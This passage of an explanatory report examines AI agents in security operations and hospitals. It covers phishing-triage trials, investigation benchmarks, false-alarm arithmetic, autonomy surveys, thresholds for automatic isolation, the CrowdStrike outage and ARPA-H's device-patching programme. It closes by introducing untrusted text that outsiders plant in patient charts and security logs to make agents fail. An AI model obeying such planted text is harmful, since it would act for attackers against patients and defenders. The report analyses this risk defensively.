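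In normal use, analysts don't review the emails that the agent clears. Bono estimated how this affects their speed by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. By that calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst who sees mostly malicious emails will find more of them per minute without being any better at recognising them.

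The calculation of the 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The pool contained only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that catches all 11 could still miss almost a quarter of such emails in the long run. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, the agent's precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails that it flags) were both about 80%. With those values, the gain falls to 5.0-fold, which is still large.

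Of every 100 malicious emails, the agent flags 80 and analysts confirm 88% of those, so the team catches 70, compared with 79 for analysts working without the agent. If analysts also reviewed the emails the agent cleared, they would catch 54% of the 20 malicious emails it missed, bringing the total to about 81.

After adjustment for experience, recall fell by 4 points. Bono concludes that analysts saved time without losing protection, because the drop was not statistically significant. But the reported p-value implies a range from about 15 points worse to about 8 points better, and the study was meant to test whether recall would stay within 3 points. Bono also sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent cleared, since analysts mostly agree with it, although the trial's figures suggest that doing so would catch about 11 malicious emails in every 100. Whether that is worth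 the analysts' time depends on how many cleared emails they would have to read.

In another Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in speed and accuracy when people used an earlier security assistant for four tasks, including summarising an incident. Evidence from live operations is harder to interpret. In a marketing paper, Microsoft credits its agents with 22.88% fewer alerts per incident. That might mean teams stopped attacks earlier, but it does not show how many attacks they missed.

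How a product gives evidence to its model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), models that received only the alert and the results of an overview query classified every malicious case as benign. When a workflow let the models request more information before deciding, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified every malicious case, and the models misclassified only 2 of 400 benign cases as malicious. Each model had 100 runs on the malicious data, so by the rule of three, GPT-5-mini's perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

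### What investigation benchmarks count as correct

Benchmarks use simulated or recorded attacks, so their designers know the right answers. The tasks range from answering multiple-choice questions to finding an attack without any clues.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft researchers helped to build, is one of the first benchmarks for agents that search logs. It uses 57 tables of logs from a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, recorded during eight simulated attacks. The researchers drew each attack as a network linking alerts to the accounts, machines and addresses involved. A language model then wrote 589 questions, each of which gives the agent one alert and asks for something connected to another. For example, the agent might learn that an account has behaved oddly and have to find the address that the attacker used later.

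A right answer earns full marks, and a wrong one earns partial credit if it contains intermediate findings, with less credit for findings further from the solution. The average score is therefore not the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly. GPT-4o marks the answers by default, which can introduce marking errors.

Scores on *ExCyTIn-Bench* have risen quickly. The best in July 2025 was 0.368, from OpenAI's o4-mini. By October, Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5. The best score in the benchmark's 2026 conference version is 0.606, from Claude Opus 4.5, according to PaperNotes.

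CyberSOCEval, part of a test suite from Meta, is further from daily work. It consists of multiple-choice questions, some with several right answers, about records of malware behaviour and 45 threat intelligence reports. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises this format for turning defenders' tasks into exams. Because the evidence is supplied with the questions, a correct answer shows that a model can interpret evidence but not that it can find it.

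*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether agents could find recorded attacks hidden in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert or question pointing to them. An agent had to query the database and submit the exact times of malicious events, which the researchers had identified using standard detection rules. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every tactic in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Opus 4.6 did this for 5 of 13 tactics and the other models for none, so none passed.

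An agent that finds 3.8% of events may miss fewer than 96% of attacks, because one attack can produce hundreds of log entries and finding a single correct one may be enough to start an investigation. In a later run with 11 models, Opus 4.6's result depended heavily on the measure. It found 4.49% of the events but had a coverage score of 0.46, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports the coverage score as 46% success.

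Agents could make only 50 queries in that run, and some stopped earlier because they treated the task as finished. Stopping early is a concern for a security team, but better software around the model might prevent it. Kumar heads Simbian, which sells such software, and so has a commercial interest in showing that models do badly without it.

### Results from newer models

Claude Opus 4.7 was the newest Claude model in the 11-model run, so the run's results are weak evidence of how current models perform. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested several newer models in July 2026 on a public exercise from Splunk, which makes log-search software. The exercise has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. A right answer earns points, and a wrong one reveals a hint that reduces the points still available.

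Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol earned 92.1% and 91.4%. But the exercise dates from 2017, and models may have seen its answers during training. Kassianik and colleagues checked this by asking the questions again with no access to the logs:

| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
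| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without investigating anything. Fable 5 scored lower, but its score is better evidence of skill because it could recall or guess little. The exercise was still easier than a real investigation because 23 of the questions included the answers to earlier ones.

Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, while Opus 4.8 got the best result with far fewer searches. The three GPT-5.6 models scored 12 to 14 points lower in a second set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues do not know whether the verification caused the drop. A security team that tested one of these models before the drop would have overestimated its later performance.

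Current models can evidently answer well-defined questions about an attack when they have the logs, but attacks that raise no alert still seem harder for them. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes SecRespond, a July 2026 test of 23 models on ten simulated networks. The models reliably found problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to find intrusions that raised no alert, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any network. Vectra AI, which sells security software, knows of no benchmark that compares the commercial products themselves.

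### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

As with sepsis alerts, even a very good agent produces mostly false flags when attacks are rare. Suppose a large organisation receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of which are real attacks. Its agent catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts.

| | Flagged | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
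| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the flags are real, and the agent closes one real attack every two days, or about 180 a year. Yet it is right about 99% of all alerts, and only one closure in about 20,000 is wrong. In general, the share of flags that are real is

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of alerts that are attacks, r is the agent's recall and f is the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags. With p at 0.001, raising recall from 95% to 99% hardly changes the precision. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises it from under 9% to 49%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 90%.

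About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample of reported phishing were malicious, and at that rate 93% of the same agent's flags would be correct. Employees have already done some of the sorting by choosing which emails to report. Good results on reported phishing therefore do not carry over to a stream of automatic alerts in which attacks are 100 times rarer.

Published figures are rarely as good as the ones in this example. Vectra AI describes SIR-Bench, in which a cloud provider's researchers tested their own agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. At those rates, 10,000 alerts would produce about 2,670 flags, and only one in 275 of them would be a real attack. The cases came from past incidents and may be harder to dismiss than ordinary alerts. The researchers estimate that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85%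 to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, so they would wrongly flag about as many alerts as the agent.

SecurityBrief quotes Simbian as saying it achieved 95% accuracy in customers' live environments, but an agent that closed all 10,000 alerts in the example would be 99.9% accurate.

### The cost of reviewing every verdict

An analyst might need two minutes to read a verdict and its explanation, or the survey average of 75 minutes to investigate the alert properly. For the 10,000 alerts above, the daily work would be:

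| Analysts review | Verdicts | At 2 minutes each | At 75 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 10,000 | 333 hours | 12,500 hours |
| Flags only | 109 | under 4 hours | 137 hours |

Spending two minutes reading each of the agent's verdicts would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and investigating every alert would take more than 1,500. One person can read just the alerts the agent flags in half a day. Thoroughly investigating all the flagged alerts still takes 17 people, so false flags matter even when the agent does most of the sorting.

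Analysts who read only the flagged alerts will miss the attack that the agent wrongly closes every two days. If they also read the closed alerts, they would catch some of these attacks. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. At that rate, 330 extra hours of reading a day would catch about one attack every four days, or one for every 1,200 hours of work. The actual catch rate would probably be lower, because it is hard to stay alert when only one in 20,000 "not malicious" verdicts is wrong, compared with one in 20 in the trial.

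A small random sample of closures can easily miss rare errors, as can the monthly samples in Utah's third phase. If analysts check 2% of closures, about 200 a day, the sample will include a wrongly closed attack about once every 100 days. Analysts would do better to focus on closures that involve administrators' accounts or important servers.

An agent that closes the alert for one real attack every two days may still miss fewer attacks than a team without an agent. If the team left a random 28% of these alerts uninvestigated, it would ignore nearly three attacks a day. A good analyst will skip the least suspicious alerts first, so a real team would probably miss fewer than that. An organisation needs to know how many attacks its present method misses before it can say whether the agent is an improvement.

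A typical organisation can review every verdict. At the survey's median of 100 alerts a day, spending two minutes on each takes a little over three hours.

### How much autonomy security teams grant

Vectra AI writes that 57% of teams using AI require a human to review every verdict, and that "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions". Both numbers come from the survey by the research firm ViB that Kohgadai reports. Only 40% of its 250 respondents used AI in their security operations, so the percentages are based on about 100 people. The margin of error on the 57% is about 10 percentage points either way, even if those people are a fair sample of the industry.

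The 30% is also easy to misread. Respondents described what their AI may do as follows:

- 13% let it only read and sort alerts.
- 44% let it recommend actions that a human carries out.
- 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically.
- 13% extend this to medium-risk actions.

These percentages add up to 100%, so each respondent is counted once. Teams that automate medium-risk actions presumably automate low-risk ones too, so 43% automate at least some actions. None granted the AI full autonomy without supervision.

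A Cloud Security Alliance survey found less autonomy, with 14% of security professionals letting AI take remedial action with no human in the loop. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, executives were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that their AI had high autonomy (18% compared with 9%). Executives may not know how their teams have configured the software. Such surveys may also miss some AI use. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

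These questions mostly concern actions such as isolating a machine, whose side effects are easy to see. *The Agentic SOC* also recommends human approval for isolating an account and lets agents do low-risk work such as adding information to alerts. It says agents investigate 75% of incoming incidents at Microsoft on their own. Its three risk tiers don't include closing an alert, although its phishing agent closes alerts without human approval. The 57% in the ViB survey is about closing alerts, and it implies that up to 43% of teams using AI let it close some before anyone has reviewed them.

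Teams have limited evidence for deciding how far to trust these verdicts. In the same survey, 30% of AI users said the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. If almost every alert is harmless, a high agreement rate mainly shows that the agent and the analysts both close harmless alerts. When asked how they check the AI's verdicts, a question that allowed several answers, 19% said they relied on accuracy figures from the vendor.

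### Why the true miss rate is unknown

When an agent wrongly flags a harmless alert, an analyst investigates and finds the mistake, but if it wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. That record stays wrong unless someone discovers the attack, through visible damage or some other way, and the team traces it back to the original alert.

An agent looks more reliable than it is when some of the attacks it misses are never discovered. Suppose an agent handles 300 attacks in a month, flags 285 and wrongly closes the other 15. If the team later discovers three of the 15, its records will show 288 attacks and a miss rate of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. A team that investigates less will discover fewer misses, so its agent will appear more reliable.

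Searching for hidden attackers reveals some missed attacks. In the ViB survey, 38% of respondents said such a search had found malicious activity that their detection tools missed, compared with 49% among teams that searched at least weekly. The survey does not show how much of this activity had produced an alert that somebody closed.

Feedback from analysts has the same gap. Analysts mostly see the emails that Microsoft's agent flags, so they will mostly correct false flags. Even if each correction is right, together they could teach the agent to clear more emails, while few lessons would teach it to flag more. Counting the lessons that favour each verdict would be a simple check.

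The most direct way to measure misses is to stage harmless versions of real attacks, mix the resulting alerts with ordinary ones and count how many of the staged alerts the agent closes. If the agent catches all of about 60 varied attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks like these. The team should repeat the test after changing the model or giving the agent a batch of new lessons. The team can only stage attacks it knows about, so the agent could miss new kinds of attack much more often.

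## Automatic containment and patching, and what they can break

A security agent that detects an attack can leave the response to an analyst or act by itself. Acting quickly may keep the attacker from reaching other machines. But the agent may be wrong, and most defensive actions switch something off. If the agent disconnects an accountant's laptop by mistake, the accountant loses an hour or two, but disconnecting a hospital's medication server could stop nurses on every ward from checking doses.

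### Four actions and how to undo them

A response agent may isolate a machine, disable an account or block traffic to contain an attack that is under way. It may also install a patch, a software change that removes a flaw before attackers use it. The speeds below are typical and vary between products and networks.

| Action | How fast it works | How to undo it | What a mistake can break |
|---|---|---|---|
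| Isolate a machine | Within minutes, if the machine is online | Send a release command, which also takes minutes | Everything the machine does for other people and devices |
| Disable an account | At once for new logins, later for sessions already open | Re-enable the account | The user's work, and any program that logs in with the account |
| Block traffic | Seconds to minutes | Delete the rule | Every service that uses the blocked address |
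| Install a patch | Minutes to hours, often with a restart | Restore the old version, which is not always possible | Anything that relied on the old version, or the machine itself |

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, can isolate devices, disable accounts and block addresses without a person approving each case, which is A3 on the autonomy scale. The commands are the same whether an agent or simpler automation issues them. According to Microsoft, Defender isolates a device for a set time when it detects with high confidence that an attacker is working from it, and staff can reconnect the device sooner. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular services and limits the feature to workstations, which excludes servers, where a mistake would do the most harm.

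Isolating a device can be hard to undo. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security company Red Canary, covers devices that stay cut off. Staff without the right permissions may find the release option greyed out, or may not see the device in the list. If the analyst on call at 02:10 is one of them, the laptop stays isolated until morning. A team should practise releasing devices before it lets an agent isolate any.

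Disabling an account can interrupt a service, because some accounts are used by programs. A hospital may use one to copy laboratory results into patient records, and disabling it stops the results for every patient. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has warned that an attacker could in some conditions turn automatic response against legitimate accounts, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). An organisation therefore needs at least one emergency administrator account that the agent cannot disable. Without one, the people who could reverse a mistake may be unable to log in.

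The Australian Signals Directorate would restrict autonomous actions to reversible ones, but reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. An agent that disconnects a server can reconnect it ten minutes later, but by then a nurse who could not see a patient's allergies may have given the wrong drug.

### The case for speed

Attackers rarely stop at the first machine they enter. Security companies call the time an attacker takes to reach a second machine the breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. According to *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026), the average breakout was 65% faster than in 2024, and in one case the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

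A thorough investigation takes analysts 75 minutes on average, according to the survey of security teams in the previous section, so a team that always finished investigating before isolating a machine would usually be too late. An analyst can instead isolate the machine within a minute or two of looking at the alert and investigate afterwards. Most of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to look, so automatic isolation helps most at night and in organisations with no night shift. Automatic isolation probably would not stop the 27-second attacker, because an agent also needs time to gather evidence.

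CrowdStrike sells automatic defences and measured only the intrusions it saw. The breakout time also excludes attackers who never reached a second machine. The figures show how fast successful criminals can be, but an organisation would need its own records to know how often it faces them.

Slow containment can be expensive for a hospital. When a successful attack forces hospitals onto paper and other emergency procedures, the disruption lasts upwards of 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage. The effects also spread to other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. The attack did not hit either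 department, but more ambulances arrived, patients waited longer and more of them left without being seen.

### How sure an agent should be before it isolates a machine

A simple calculation compares the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, C the harm from isolating the machine wrongly, and L the harm from leaving a real attack unchecked.

| | Real attack (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) |
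|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 0 | C |
| Leave connected | L | 0 |

On average, isolating costs (1 − p) × C and leaving the machine connected costs p × L. Isolating is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)

If wrongly isolating an office laptop does 1 unit of harm and an unchecked attack does 20, the threshold for isolating the laptop is an attack probability of 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If wrongly isolating a medication server does 20 units of harm and an unchecked attack still does 20, the server's threshold is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

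In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, slightly under 9% of the alerts the agent flagged were real attacks. By this formula, a flag justifies isolating a laptop but is far from enough to justify isolating the medication server. The agent can only make that distinction if it has accurate information about what each machine is for, so an out-of-date equipment list is a safety problem even when the agent's verdicts are good.

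The formula makes some strong assumptions, and changing them moves the thresholds a long way:

| Assumption | Laptop | Medication server |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, L = 20 | 5% | 50% |
| Isolation prevents only half of the loss | 9% | 67% |
| Isolation costs C even when the attack is real | 5% | 100% |
| An attack through the server costs 200 | 5% | 9% |
| An analyst will decide correctly after a tenth of the loss has occurred | 33% | 91% |

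The 100% arises because wards lose the medication server whenever the agent isolates it, whether or not there is an attack. If the attack would also cause a loss of only 20, isolating the server never saves anything. But an attacker who controls that server can probably do much more damage than one who controls a laptop, and at a loss of 200 the basic threshold drops to 9%. Someone has to estimate the losses from isolation and from an attack for each important machine. Clinicians should help, because they know what a ward can do without and for how long, and the security team does not bear the consequences of a wrong isolation.

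The calculation that assumes an analyst will decide soon is the most useful for choosing an autonomy level. The basic formula assumes the agent must act now or never, but the agent could wait for a person. If little damage happens in the meantime, waiting is better unless the agent is nearly certain. A hospital with analysts on duty all night can therefore keep its servers at A2 and lose little by waiting. If nobody were on duty until eight, the same hospital could lose most of L in that time.

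L is hard to estimate even roughly. Suppose one in 100 unchecked attacks on a laptop grows into a $10 million outage. The average loss is then at least $100,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an accountant's lost time, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. In the example, one alert in 1,000 is real, so the agent would isolate laptops on evidence only slightly more suspicious than an average alert. Employees would soon demand that somebody turn it off, and the $200 doesn't account for that.

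The agent's p also has to be a real probability. If a language model reports 90% confidence, the team must check how often such verdicts are right before using that figure in the formula.

Finally, the formula treats each machine separately. Isolating all the laptops flagged in the example would cut off about 100 harmless ones a day, at a cost of 100, and avoid losses of 190 from real attacks. That is worthwhile if the harmless laptops are scattered across a large company. But if 40 of them are on the same few wards, because a harmless new program set off the same alert on each, those wards cannot work, even though each isolation passes the formula's test. Capping the number of machines an agent may isolate in an hour without asking a person would limit the damage from this kind of mistake.

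### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known case of one defensive mistake reaching many machines is CrowdStrike's faulty update, which people wrote and conventional software checked and distributed. No AI agent was involved, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the faulty content as separate from the AI models in the same product. The case still matters for agents that push defensive changes, because they would depend on the same kind of channel, which reaches many machines quickly and has deep access to each.

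CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updated it in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor's software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which tells the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, went to customers without stages so that it could keep up with attackers. The fault developed over several months:

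1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for detecting the misuse of named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in field 21. The sensor never had to look for the missing value. The template passed a stress test in March, and four pieces of content based on it worked without trouble in March and April.
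3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more pieces of content, one of which required a specific value in field 21. A program called the Content Validator approved it, because the validator also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
4. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It had no bounds check, a line of code that confirms an item exists before the program reads it. The sensor read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

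CrowdStrike released the content at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that in those 78 minutes it reached more than 8 million Windows systems, which went into a loop of restarts and crashes. Withdrawing the content protected machines that had not yet received it, but somebody had to repair the others by hand, one at a time. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online.

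An agent's rollback plan can fail in the same way if it relies on the machine the agent has just broken. Defender's isolation avoids this by keeping the security connection open for the release command, but a patch that stops a computer from starting leaves no such connection.

The validator could not find the mistake because it tested the content against the same wrong definition that the content's writers had used. An agent that writes a patch and then its tests may likewise build one misunderstanding into both.

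CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check within a week. It also corrected the validator and began checking the number of fields when it builds the sensor and testing every field with specific values. These changes prevent a repeat of this crash. To catch unforeseen faults, it began releasing new content in stages, first to a small "canary" group of machines and then to larger groups, pausing after each stage to look for trouble. Customers can now decide when and where to install this content. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

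### What the outage did to hospitals

No public body monitors whether American hospitals' computer systems are working. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues measured the damage using scans of hospitals' internet addresses, which they were already running every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. They compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. All the hospitals in the study used Epic's records software.

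Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34.0%) showed disruptions immediately after the update. The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services and looked up what each was for:

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 (21.8%) | Staff access to patient records, scans, fetal monitoring |
| Operational | 169 (15.4%) | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 (5.3%) | Clinical trial databases |
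| Irrelevant or unidentified | 631 (57.5%) | Donation pages, software still in testing |

About 58% of the disruptions that the address scans detected ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. A separate check of the connections that outside software uses to read patient records found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of 6 a day before and 10.5 a day afterwards. Such a large jump is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the researchers did not confirm the cause with each hospital.

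The 239 patient-facing services are a more useful figure than the total of 1,098, which includes many services whose loss patients would not notice. The 239 could understate the disruption, because scans from outside cannot detect systems that run only inside a hospital. It could also overstate it, because staff may have had another way to reach a record when its usual portal was down. The study did not measure harm to patients.

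The study suggests that C in the isolation threshold can be large for a hospital even when the fault lasts only a few hours. A five-hour outage is far shorter than 24 days of recovery from an attack, which favours isolating systems on suspicion. But the danger does not rise evenly with time, and the first hour, before staff have found the paper forms, may be worse than the tenth.

### How much a staged release protects

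If CrowdStrike had first sent the content to 1% of those machines and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The wait could have been short, since the crashes began almost at once. But if a patch made a program slowly run out of memory, it might take a week for anyone to notice.

Stages work less well in a hospital, which may own only a few dozen of each device. If a fault affects a share q of devices, the chance that a first group of n devices reveals it is

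1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a hospital has 40 infusion pumps of one model and patches four of them first. If the patch fails on one pump in 20, perhaps those with an older circuit board, the first group has a 19% chance of including a failure. The hospital would probably go on to patch all 40 and lose about two. A manufacturer that tried the patch on 60 pumps in several hospitals would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A hospital acting alone can raise its chance of finding the fault by putting one pump of each age and version in the first group instead of choosing at random.

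An agent that manages a staged release needs a rule for stopping it, and software outside the agent should enforce that rule. A machine that doesn't report back must be counted as failed, because a crashed machine cannot report that it has crashed. One reasonable rule would halt the release if more than two machines failed to report back within ten minutes.

Each pause in a rollout also leaves the unpatched machines exposed, and publishing a patch can help attackers. Google has reported that criminals use AI, including agents, to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). An hour's pause adds little exposure and would catch a crash like CrowdStrike's. Whether to wait a week to catch faults that appear more slowly depends on how soon attackers are likely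 to use the flaw.

### The outages of November 2026

AI has made that choice more urgent by finding flaws faster. In May 2026, hospital technology chiefs were preparing for a surge of patches because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia was arranging same-day patching with its clinical departments, according to *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* in Becker's.

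Six months later, seven large organisations had outages within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a later version of the Associated Press story, gives the dates:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, involving a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Maintenance that set off more traffic than old routers could handle |
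| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None reported |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, according to the agency |

The aviation fault caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of either. Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage. In a separate incident, attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

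The NSA's outage is the only one that officials have tied to flaws AI helped to find. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, affect PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October, the NSA and two other US agencies told organisations to patch at once or take the affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Four weeks later, the NSA's classified network went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching for PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up". The NSA called the work scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account but doesn't mention that the patching was urgent.

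Four of the seven outages followed a deliberate change to a system (those at Microsoft, the aviation agency, Apple and the NSA), but only the NSA's is known to have involved an urgent security patch. The stated causes therefore only partly support the view of Senator Mark Warner, who saw good reason to believe that the disruptions as a group were side effects of making systems safer. A cluster in one week is also poor evidence that outages are becoming more common. After an earlier run in October and November 2025, experts said that the number was not rising and that more organisations now depended on the same few suppliers, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. In one of those earlier failures, which resembled CrowdStrike's, a file at the web security firm Cloudflare unexpectedly doubled in size and spread across its network.

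Nobody has reported that an agent installed any of the patches in November 2026. AI found the flaws and so increased the number of urgent changes people had to make. Agents could take on some of that work, but Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

### Automated patching for hospitals

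Hospitals find it especially hard to follow advice to patch or disconnect, because a scanner or ventilator may be in use when the warning arrives. They take 491 days on average to apply a critical security update to their equipment, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026). Security teams are short of staff, and clinicians put updates off because they fear disruption to their work, a reasonable fear after the faulty CrowdStrike update.

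ARPA-H, the US agency that funds health research, launched a programme called UPGRADE in May 2024 to cut the delay to days. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* page divides the work into four parts, which would fit together like this for a flaw in an infusion pump:

1. A detection tool finds the flaw in the pump's software.
2. Another tool develops a defence. This might be a patch, or a change to the network that keeps attackers from reaching the flaw.
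3. The defence runs on a digital twin, a software copy of the pump within a simulated hospital network.
4. A platform brings the results together for the hospital's technical staff and helps them to install the fix.

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten teams that will initially share up to $43 million. Aarno Labs is working on automatic fixes with mathematical proofs of correctness. Trail of Bits is building an AI system that creates and tests several different fixes for each flaw, which might reduce the risk that the same misunderstanding affects both a patch and its tests.

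ARPA-H describes the goal as autonomous defence, but at least one of the designs requires human approval. In Vanderbilt University's system, staff give final approval to each fix on a dashboard that also estimates the fix's effect on patient care, according to *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026). This arrangement is A2, though a hospital could later let the system install low-risk patches by itself, much as Utah relaxes the review of AI prescriptions in stages.

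Testing on a simulation puts no patient at risk, and it can cover every version that has a digital twin, which a first group of four pumps cannot. But a twin reveals only the faults it reproduces. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* tells applicants that twins need not imitate a device's physical behaviour, although some may include simulated patients. A simulated pump could therefore restart correctly after a patch and answer every network message while the real one delivers the wrong dose. Vanderbilt plans to use language models to build its twins from public source code and user manuals. A manual describes how a device should behave, but the dangerous faults may be where the real device behaves differently. CrowdStrike's tests did not catch its faulty update for a similar reason, since none of them resembled the content it eventually sent out.

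Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads the Georgia Institute of Technology's project, says that a laboratory cannot recreate the variety of devices and connections in a hospital (TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses*). His team is working with three local health systems to map real networks and simulate them. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller testbed, outside the programme, that combines simulated patient records with the control systems that run a building's equipment. Its control messages make the round trip in about a millisecond, which shows that the simulation is responsive but gives little evidence about whether a defence that works there is safe on a ward.

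The Siemens Healthineers team plans to use medical records to simulate how patients and staff move through departments such as imaging, then recommend which machines to patch first, and when. This amounts to estimating C in the isolation threshold hour by hour. Restarting a scanner at three in the morning may cause little disruption if the emergency department has another, even if losing it at ten in the morning would cause a great deal.

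UPGRADE is at an early stage. In May 2026 the Georgia project was in the first of about three years, and Siemens Healthineers announced its first-phase contract in June. Northeastern University has 12 months in its first phase to simulate more than 1,500 pieces of equipment. The teams have announced plans and simulations, but no patch installed in a working hospital. The programme also excludes attacks in progress, so it won't help a hospital decide whether to isolate a suspicious medication server. For that, the hospital still needs its own list of machines that an agent may not act on, and narrower measures such as cutting a server's internet connection while the wards can still reach it.

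Teams enter the second phase only if they do well enough on ARPA-H's measures in the first. One useful measure would be how often the simulation misses a fault. A team could take patches that passed the simulation, install them on real devices not in clinical use, and count the faults that the simulation had not predicted.

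## Untrusted text in patient charts and security logs

The failures so far were mostly accidents, but an outsider can also deliberately make an agent fail by writing text it will read. Clinical agents read patients' messages, letters from other hospitals and notes that staff have copied from elsewhere. Security agents read emails and log entries. Much of this is untrusted text, which means its writer has no authority to instruct the agent.

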